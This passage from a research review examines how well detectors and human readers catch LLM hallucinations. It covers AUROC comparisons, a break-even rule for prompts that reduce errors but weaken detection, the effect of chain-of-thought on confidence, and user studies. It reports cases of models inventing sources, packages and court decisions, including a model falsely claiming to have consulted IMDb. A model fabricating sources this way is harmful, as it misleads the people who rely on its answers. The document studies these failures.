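Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors using the same answers, the same labels from a judge model, and no abstentions. These are some of the AUROCs for two open models:

| Detector | Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions, Qwen3 14B | Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | Summaries, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 68% | 64% | 56% | 54% |
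| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 74% | 63% | 64% | 59% |
| Perplexity | 76% | 67% | 64% | 54% |
| Semantic entropy | 63% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| EigenScore | 62% | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 81% | 74% | 67% | 65% |

The probe did best on both tasks, but none of these detectors worked well on summaries. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did better than semantic entropy, which needs several. This may be partly because Li and colleagues sampled only five answers per question. *The Illusion of Progress* sampled ten and found an average AUROC of 76% for semantic entropy on the same Llama model, though with different questions.

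Studies also disagree about how well probes detect errors in answers based on documents. On RAGTruth, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 78% for SAPLMA with Llama 3.1 8B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 46% with Llama 3.3 70B, and nearly all their other methods were also close to chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used human experts' labels, while Li and colleagues had the tested model write new answers and a judge model label them. The two tests may therefore have measured different things, even though both used RAGTruth, and neither figure is a safe estimate for a new application.

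The highest scores on freely available models come from probes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports scores of 94–96% for simple probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These scores use the best stage of the calculation for each model and question set. A developer would have to choose that stage in advance, so results in practice could be lower.

Outsiders can't usually apply probes to the leading commercial models, and evidence about other detectors is thin because these models make so few errors on the tests. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 92% for GPT-5's stated confidence, but GPT-5 got only about six of the 108 questions wrong. If one of those errors had ranked last instead of first, the AUROC would have fallen by 17 points. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC can't be calculated.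 GPT-6 Sol made too few errors on the rheumatology exam for a reliable estimate. On the study's other question set, its AUROC was 78%, with an interval of 64% to 91%.

### Undetected errors

A prompt can change both the error rate and the share of errors that a detector catches. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting reduces hallucinations but also weakens detectors. To judge whether such a prompt helps, we need to combine the two effects.

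Let h be the error rate and d the share of errors that the detector catches at its chosen threshold. Out of N outputs, hN are wrong and the detector catches dhN of them, which leaves hN(1 − d). Dividing by N gives the undetected error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass unflagged:

> u = h(1 − d)

Here is what happens if a prompt halves the number of errors but detection falls from 80% to 50%:

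| Per 1,000 outputs | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 50 |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 50 |

With 1 for the old prompt and 2 for the new one, the new prompt reduces undetected errors only if h₂(1 − d₂) is less than h₁(1 − d₁). Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

> h₂/h₁ < (1 − d₁)/(1 − d₂)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The new prompt would have to reduce errors to fewer than 80 per 1,000, but it leaves 100.

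The better the detector, the more a small loss of detection matters. If detection falls from 95% to 90%, the share of errors missed doubles, so the prompt must more than halve the error rate to compensate. If detection falls from 20% to 10%, cutting the error rate by just over 11% is enough.

The detection rate can fall even if a prompt doesn't make any errors harder to detect. Suppose the new prompt had only removed 100 of the 160 errors that the detector used to catch. The detection rate would fall to 60%, because 60 of the remaining 100 errors would be detectable, but the number of undetected errors would stay at 40. For that number to rise to 50, the prompt must have introduced new undetectable errors or made existing ones harder to detect.

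The rule counts only undetected errors, so a prompt that fails it may still be worth using. If every error the new prompt removed became a right answer, users would get 100 more right answers per 1,000, and reviewers would have 110 fewer flagged errors to correct.

To apply the rule, a developer has to measure d for both prompts at the same false-alarm rate, since a detector can catch more errors by flagging more answers. An AUROC isn't enough, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different shares of errors at the threshold the developer uses.

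## Whether step-by-step reasoning hides errors from detectors

Chain-of-thought prompting can produce the trade-off that the break-even rule describes. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model is asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The correct answer is early January, but the model outputs "during the summer", and a detector gives this a high hallucination score. When prompted to reason, the model generates some steps about the Earth's orbit and gives the same wrong answer, but the detector's score is only average.

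To find out how general this is, Cheng and colleagues compared direct answers with answers to three kinds of reasoning prompt:

- Chain-of-thought tells the model to think step by step.
- Least-to-most asks the model which subproblems it must solve first.
- Minimum reasoning path tells the model to reason in several steps and to do as many basic operations as possible in each.

They began with a pilot on multiple-choice questions. The model either chose an option at once or wrote its reasoning first, and they recorded the probability it gave each option. The table shows some results for direct answers and for the chain-of-thought prompt. Entropy is lower when the probability is concentrated on one option, and the AUROC measures how well the option probabilities detect errors.

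| Model and test | Accuracy | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% → 97.7% | 24.0 → 6.6 | 86.0% → 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU (57 subjects) | 80.8% → 91.6% | 46.9 → 21.4 | 80.0% → 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 67.7 → 4.9 | 78.2% → 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 80.7 → 10.6 | 71.8% → 64.2% |

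With step-by-step reasoning, the DeepSeek model and Llama both became more accurate and more certain, but their certainty became a worse indicator of which answers were right. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the DeepSeek model was more certain than Llama even though it made about five times as many errors.

The main experiment tested the pilot's three models (the two in the table and Mistral-7B) and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on four tasks in which the models write their own answers. Three tasks used question sets, namely TriviaQA, HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and things. The fourth was summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Cheng and colleagues labelled errors both by the words an answer shared with a reference answer and by how similar the two were in meaning.

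They tested eight detectors. Five were perplexity, EigenScore, stated certainty and two versions of SelfCheckGPT. One version is the contradiction version, and the other asks the model whether its repeated answers support each sentence. The remaining three detectors use the model's internals. Sharpness measures how concentrated the activations are across the words of the prompt. LLM-Check gives two scores, one based on activations and the other on attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens.

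One TriviaQA question asked for Walter Matthau's first movie. With the least-to-most prompt, the model's answer could include a phrase such as "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had consulted neither. The answer was wrong, but the model's stated certainty in it rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

### Why reasoning could weaken detection

Step-by-step reasoning makes the answer it leads to more probable, whether that answer is right or wrong. The scores of right and wrong answers therefore move closer together, so a detector has more trouble telling them apart.

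There is good evidence that models assign a higher probability to their answers when they reason first. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave the MMLU questions to seven models, including GPT-4o, and found that reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tracked this probability token by token in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 with or without reasoning. Its confidence in 3 rises as the reasoning converges on that number and ends up higher than when the model answers directly. By the time the model writes its answer, it is mostly completing a text that already implies that answer.

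The length of the reasoning doesn't explain this. Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average.

Step-by-step reasoning raises the probability a model assigns to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and Fu and colleagues found that the increase was larger for wrong answers. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because a right answer that already has a probability of 95% can gain at most five percentage points.

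Fu and colleagues measured calibration, so their results show overconfidence, which doesn't necessarily make detection worse because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The pilot results above are more direct evidence, as are those of Welch and colleagues, who tested how well several scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. With reasoning, scores based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens ranked answers less well, even where accuracy improved.

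### How strong the main result is

In the main experiment, AUROC fell in 440 of 768 settings (57%), where a setting is one combination of prompt, model, task, labelling method and detector. If reasoning had no effect, about half would fall by chance. The appendix gives AUROCs for only 726 settings, because it has none for stated certainty on the summaries or for the DeepSeek model on these tasks, so the share that fell is closer to 61%.

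Chance would almost never produce a share that high in 726 independent tests, but these settings overlap heavily because all eight detectors scored the same models' answers to the same questions. Perplexity and Sharpness gave almost identical results, so a fall in one is nearly always counted again in the other. AUROC fell in more than half of the settings for each of the four models, which is reassuring, but four models are a small sample.

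The measured drop in detector performance seems to depend partly on how answers are labelled. With reasoning prompts, AUROC fell in 67% of the settings that used word-overlap labels, but in only 54% of those that used labels based on meaning. Word-overlap labels such as ROUGE can mark long correct answers as wrong, and reasoning prompts encourage extra words. Llama, for example, often added phrases such as "Based on the above steps". If more correct answers are mislabelled, AUROC can fall even though the detector works as well as before.

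The labels based on meaning also have problems. By these labels, the chain-of-thought prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HaluEval from 40% to 77%, but by word overlap it rose only from 30% to 37%. If accuracy had really almost doubled, both measures should have shown it. With the least-to-most prompt, accuracy was 39% by meaning and 37% by word overlap. In a check of 150 answers, both kinds of label correlated only moderately with human judgements (0.66 to 0.69). Neither kind is clearly better, so the overall effect on detection could be anything from small to substantial.

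### Which detectors suffer most

The next table counts the settings in which each detector's AUROC fell.

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | Labels based on meaning | Share of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | 22 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 78% |
| SelfCheckGPT (asks the model) | 40 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 71% |
| Sharpness | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 71% |
| Perplexity | 41 of 48 | 23 of 48 | 67% |
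| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions) | 35 of 48 | 21 of 48 | 58% |
| LLM-Check, activations | 26 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 55% |
| EigenScore | 20 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 50% |
| LLM-Check, attention | 18 of 48 | 23 of 48 | 43% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning most harms methods that ask the model to evaluate itself, and that methods based on agreement between answers are more robust than those based on the model's internals. The counts support the first conclusion but don't clearly support the second, because both LLM-Check scores fell less often than the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT.

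The counts also don't show how far each AUROC fell. On the DeepSeek model's TriviaQA answers, labelled by word overlap, the contradiction version dropped from 71% to about 55%, barely better than guessing. The attention score may look robust because its AUROC was often already low. On PopQA, also labelled by word overlap, it was only 52–58% before any reasoning.

None of the AUROCs is below 50%, even though the same detector's correlation with answer quality is positive for some models and negative for others. Cheng and colleagues seem to have reversed any detector that ranked answers backwards, so that an AUROC of 40% became 60%. If so, a detector could appear to work well after reasoning had reversed its ranking, and the count of AUROCs that fell would be too low.

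*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports such a reversal in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the weights. A more probable answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on.

Cheng and colleagues also report that advanced detectors lose their usual advantage over perplexity when the model reasons. But their appendix shows a case where that advantage was absent even without reasoning. Perplexity was the best of the eight detectors for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with labels based on meaning.

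### Whether the remaining errors are just harder

The strongest objection is that reasoning may only remove the errors a detector would have caught anyway, without hiding any others. The comparisons by Cheng and colleagues can't rule this out, because the wrong answers with reasoning and those without it mostly come from different questions.

A fairer test compares the same errors with and without reasoning. Fu and colleagues came close to this by looking only at questions on which a model chose the same option both ways. With reasoning, calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) rose on these questions for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The answers hadn't changed, so harder errors can't explain the increase.

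Across all questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. With reasoning, the model was still more confident, but it also got more answers right. The same was true of GPT-4o-mini, but calibration got worse for the five smaller models.

This supports the claim that reasoning makes existing errors look more certain, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in AUROC comes from that effect and how much from the easier errors disappearing. Researchers could separate the two by calculating AUROC only on questions where reasoning doesn't change whether the model is right.

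### Whether agreement still exposes errors

Repeated answers can reveal errors that inflated probabilities hide, because each attempt can follow a different line of reasoning. In the Matthau example, the correct movie, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore and 1 of the 20 sampled for SelfCheckGPT. Welch and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that agreement among the answers was still a reliable sign of correctness when models reasoned step by step, and often a better one than without reasoning.

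Althoubi's results are less encouraging. The study compared Qwen3's two modes on five sets of mathematics and exam questions, at two model sizes. For each problem, it calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same:

> C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of times the model answers the problem incorrectly, and nₐ is the number of times it gives a particular wrong answer a. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it wrong five times, with three answers of 12 and two of 15. Then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 40%. If all five wrong answers were 12, C would be 100%.

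This chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 38% to 51% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions. Harder problems don't seem to explain the increase. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes had produced at least two wrong answers, the chance was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

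With step-by-step reasoning, wrong answers matched each other about 1.4 times as often across the ten comparisons, so a detector that treats agreement as a sign of correctness will miss a larger share of the errors. But reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, or by a factor of 2.7. Combining the two changes gives a rough estimate that matching errors fell by about half.

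The two sets of findings are compatible, because agreement can remain one of the better signals even though reasoning makes it miss a larger share of errors. The estimate comes from mathematics and exam questions, where reasoning helps a lot. If a model doesn't know a fact and can't work it out, reasoning may make its errors more consistent without making them rarer.

### When better accuracy makes up for weaker detection

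To apply the break-even rule, we need to know the share of errors a detector catches, which Cheng and colleagues don't report. We can estimate it from AUROC by assuming that the detector's scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, and that the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of right answers. The table gives these estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, using option probabilities for ARC-Challenge, and perplexity with labels based on meaning for TriviaQA.

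| Task | Errors per 1,000 | AUROC | Errors caught | Undetected errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, direct | 95 | 86.0% | 60% | 38 |
| ARC-Challenge, chain-of-thought | 23 | 77.4% | 41% | 14 |
| TriviaQA, direct | 144 | 79.3% | 45% | 79 |
| TriviaQA, chain-of-thought | 148 | 75.0% | 37% | 93 |

Reasoning is clearly worthwhile on ARC-Challenge, where it removes about three quarters of the errors. Even if the detector caught none of the remaining errors, only 23 per 1,000 would go undetected. Without reasoning, the detector would have to catch more than 75% of the errors to leave fewer undetected.

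The pilot's accuracy figures may be too high. It reports 91.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with reasoning, but Fu and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.28 for the same model on the same test. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so an overconfident model with that error must have an accuracy of 72% or less. The appendix describes how the pilot worked but doesn't explain the difference. The conclusion about ARC-Challenge doesn't depend on the exact gain, because at the estimated detection rates, reasoning has to remove only 31% of the errors to break even.

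On TriviaQA, reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged and all eight detectors got worse, so accuracy gains did not make up for the weaker detection. When answers are labeled by word overlap instead, errors fall from 206 to 184 per 1,000, but undetected errors still rise slightly, from about 127 to 130. We would expect this on questions that mostly require recalling a fact, since they leave little to work out by reasoning.

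Llama's summaries hardly changed in quality either. Their similarity to the reference summaries went from 91.8% to 91.1% by meaning and from 22.1% to 23.3% by word overlap. With labels based on meaning, perplexity's AUROC fell from 57% to 55%. This is also a net loss, but a small one because perplexity was barely better than guessing to start with. For the DeepSeek model, it fell further, from 68% to 58%. These labels come from comparing each summary with a reference summary, not with the article, so a summary that chose different but accurate details could count as a hallucination. The results are therefore weak evidence of how reasoning affects the detection of ungrounded claims.

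Welch and colleagues found the same pattern using a measure that averages the undetected error rate over all thresholds. For scores based on token probabilities, reasoning improved this measure only on the two tests where it greatly increased accuracy, both of which require complex reasoning about images.

Reasoning can also reduce accuracy, in which case no gain in accuracy offsets the weaker detection. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Cheng and colleagues found that the chain-of-thought prompt lowered the DeepSeek model's share of truthful answers from 56% to 21%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on tests of factual knowledge, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

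### Models trained to reason

Stated certainty suffered most in the experiments above, but Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that models trained to reason state their confidence more accurately. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. For example, GLM-Z1 was about as accurate on TriviaQA as the ordinary GLM-4 (82% and 81%), but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 78%, compared with 68% for GLM-4.

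Researchers attribute the better calibration of reasoning models to habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking. In one example, the correct answer was the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. The model's confidence rose when its reasoning mentioned that he had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out, although its answer stayed the same throughout. Calibration got worse when these habits were removed from the reasoning, and it improved in ordinary models when examples in the prompt demonstrated them.

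These results conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues compared two kinds of reasoning, while Cheng and colleagues compared reasoning with none. Yoon and colleagues told the ordinary models to reason step by step too, and told every model to assess its confidence before stating it. Reasoning may inflate a model's confidence when it only builds a case for one answer, and may correct it when it tests that answer against alternatives. Developers might therefore ask the model to consider other answers as well as explain its own.

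A model's expressions of doubt aren't necessarily useful. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to reason made them admit uncertainty more often, but these admissions were often unrelated, or negatively related, to whether the answer was right.

Step-by-step reasoning does not make every error signal more reliable. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. The entropy of the answer had an AUROC of 90% for the ordinary version and 49%, close to chance, for the version that reasons. The reasoning version's errors could still be detected from its reasoning text, whose entropy had an AUROC of 79% and whose length alone had an AUROC of 78%.

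### Detectors that read the reasoning

Wang and colleagues designed a detector called RACE to use these signs. It samples several responses, and a small language model reduces the reasoning in each to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how much the steps in the main response contradict the reasoning in the other responses
- how much the answers vary
- how poorly the main response's reasoning predicts the answers in the other responses
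- what share of the names and other entities in the original reasoning is missing from the shortened version, which suggests that the model was speculating

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, tested RACE against other detectors and their own method, ARS. The AUROCs below are for TriviaQA questions answered by two models trained to reason:

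| Detector | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | 36% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 53% | 49% |
| Semantic entropy | 58% | 50% |
| RACE | 87% | 50% |
| Probe on the answer's activations | 87% | 49% |
| ARS | 89% | 89% |

RACE worked well for one model but did no better than guessing for the other. On MATH-500, its AUROC was only 63% for Qwen3-8B and 54% for the DeepSeek model. Stated certainty did worse than guessing on Qwen3-8B, so the improvement Yoon and colleagues found in models four times as large may depend on the model or on how the prompt asks for confidence.

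During training, ARS tests how easily an answer changes by adding small random changes to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, then letting the model finish its answer. A right answer should usually survive these changes, which are more likely to alter a wrong one. ARS learns to transform the activations so that those leading to the same answer are close together and those leading to different answers are far apart. A detector then uses the transformed activations. After training, the detector needs only one response, and the version in the table learned without labelled errors.

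These results come from ARS's developers, who tested it on four open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Like probes, ARS needs access to a model's activations.

Giving a detector the reasoning that preceded an answer sometimes made detection worse when Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the same Qwen3-8B answers with and without it. One reason may be that much of the reasoning has little to do with whether the answer is right. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports that these irrelevant steps dilute the useful signal, and that filtering them out improved a range of detectors.

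Some detectors that appear to evaluate the reasoning may not actually do so. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on five models and four benchmarks and found that many relied on surface features of the final answer more than standard evaluations suggest. A developer could check for this by pairing the same final answer with sound reasoning and with faulty reasoning, then seeing whether the detector's scores differ.

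## Whether readers notice fabricated content

Most people who use a chatbot judge its answers by reading them, without running a detector, and researchers can score their judgements the same way they score a detector's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The questions covered all levels of model confidence, so the models got 50–63% of them right.

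For the 122 participants who saw the models' default explanations, the estimates had an average AUROC of 59–60%, slightly better than guessing. The models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 75–78% on the same questions. Assuming bell curves of equal width again, readers who wrongly doubted 10% of the right answers would notice about 17% of the wrong ones, while the models' confidence would flag roughly 40% at the same false-alarm rate. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't measurably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models make fewer errors, but these results give no reason to think that readers find the remaining ones easier to spot.

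### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the prompts that produced the explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind of response, with a median of nine words, contained only the answer and a statement of confidence. The 179 participants had more confidence in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and still more in those with long explanations. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. (Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because this one assigned the statements of confidence without regard to whether the answer was likely to be right.)

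Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with the answers. They gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response contained an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

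| Response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

When shown only an answer, participants agreed with it more often if it was wrong, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, the increase was 8.7 points with sources but only 4.6 points without them, and the smaller increase, taken alone, could be due to chance.

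Asking for explanations may still do more good than harm. Readers accepted 78% of the bare wrong answers and 83% of those with explanations. By the break-even rule, a prompt that elicits explanations only has to reduce errors by more than about 6% for readers to accept fewer of them overall. Step-by-step reasoning can easily do this, except perhaps on questions that only require recalling a fact. The required reduction is small because readers missed most of the errors even without explanations.

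### Hedged wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded by prompting the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Explanations that included "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in the answers for all three models. But an instruction to always sound unsure would lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones.

Prompting a model to express doubt can make it fabricate reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together in a collision have the same velocity afterwards. When prompted to express doubt, it said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

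Hedges are more useful when they match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. In this simulation, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the default explanations. A developer can't get the same effect from a fixed instruction, because the method reads the model's token probabilities before choosing the wording of a second prompt. If the model decides when to hedge, the benefit depends on how well it expresses its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models of that period systematically failed to do so.

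Even the matched hedges didn't help participants find the right answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers using the model's response and what they knew. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge is probably more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

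Signs of confidence had only a small effect in a much larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. That difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 55%.

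Some of the screenshots also indicated high or low confidence, with a label, a percentage or a phrase in the answer. High confidence raised the average rating by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, which was about the same as the difference between right and wrong answers. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so readers rated a wrong answer with high confidence about as highly as a right answer with low confidence.

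Readers also disagree about what a chatbot's stated confidence means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the exact wording of openings like "I'm not sure, but..." strongly affected how much people relied on the answers.

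### Sources and contradictions

In the experiment with Theta, links to sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Explanations didn't have this effect, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Part of the benefit probably came from opening the links. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click and 20% for those who had no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

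Links can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence in their own answers was 4.9 out of 7 without links and 5.4 with them. All the links were real and relevant, because Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine. A model without search may invent its references, which could make readers who don't open them more confident without protecting them from errors.

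A contradiction in the explanation can also expose an error. In its wrong response about Brazil, Theta answered yes but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Participants still accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions rather than from the contradictions.

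This suggests that asking for supporting figures can help, since it gives readers something to check. It also suggests that asking a model to revise its own draft carries a risk, because the revision might remove the contradiction but keep the wrong answer, leaving readers with one less clue to the error.

### Errors that surface when code runs

Some errors become obvious without a careful reader. Dasu and colleagues sorted the hallucinated responses in their coding study by the earliest point at which the code would fail:

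| Type of request | Would fail to install, import or compile | Would run, with only a false claim to reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible tasks | 5% | 80% |
| Nonexistent packages and features | 79% | 18% |
| All hallucinated responses | 49% | 43% |

Code that imports a nonexistent package usually fails with an error message, so the programmer can see that something is wrong even if the response sounded certain. Code that runs but doesn't do what the response describes produces no such message. For example, one request was for code that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. This is impossible, but ordinary counting code would run and pass a small test. Someone would have to check the claim about memory to find the error.

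Most of the hallucinated responses expressed no doubt. Only about a quarter of the hallucinated responses with runnable code included a warning, and confident responses with runnable code made up 21% of all hallucinations. These shares are approximate because the judge model's labels for how the model had behaved matched the human labels in only 67% of the cases checked. The labels for where the code would fail matched in 29 of 30 cases.

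An invented package name doesn't always cause an error message, because an attacker may register the name or it may already belong to another package. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the real pywfm does something unrelated. Invented details can also discourage checking. MiniMax-M3 attributed a nonexistent package for cleaning up user input to Microsoft, which gives a programmer less reason to look it up.

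Dasu and colleagues classified the code but didn't test whether programmers notice the errors, or whether an instruction to flag doubtful claims would produce more warnings.

### Invented citations in court

When a lawyer cites a court case that doesn't exist, no one finds out unless someone looks it up. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca. In 2023, two New York lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

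The database held 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

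With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it counts errors that somebody caught. We don't know how many went unnoticed, so we can't calculate a detection rate. A falling count could mean that errors have become rarer or that people catch fewer of them.

*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's observation in February that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to find than invented cases. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass a search that confirms only that the case exists.

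Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check citations, but they don't always find the errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Arizona employment case in which the defence identified many fabricated citations in the plaintiff's filings. But in Noland v. Land of the Free, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabrications only after the court demanded an explanation, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

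A better way to study detection is to look for errors directly, whether or not anyone has noticed them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderation and journal publication processes caught only a fraction of them.

### Which prompts researchers have tested on readers

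The court and citation data don't show what prompts people used, and most of the experiments with readers didn't vary the prompt. Kim and colleagues edited finished responses, and Warren and colleagues added labels and phrases to screenshots. Steyvers and colleagues did vary the prompt, but only after the model had chosen its answer, so their prompts couldn't affect how often it was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary use. Sixteen people answered three questions each with the help of ChatGPT, then tried them again with follow-up prompts, such as requests for sources or "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, a wrong answer became right, and in two of those ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample is small, but the follow-up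 prompts seem to have raised confidence more than accuracy.

The evidence so far best supports asking the model for real sources, provided that readers open them. Asking for the relevant passage as well might help, since the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts, which take less effort to check. Hedges can help if they match the model's actual confidence, while longer explanations and a confident tone mostly raise trust. None of these experiments compared complete prompts, such as one with and one without step-by-step reasoning, on both how many errors the model made and how many its readers missed.

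## How accurate current models are when the answer is in a document

Models still make errors when the prompt includes a document that contains the answer, and three large benchmarks measure how often.

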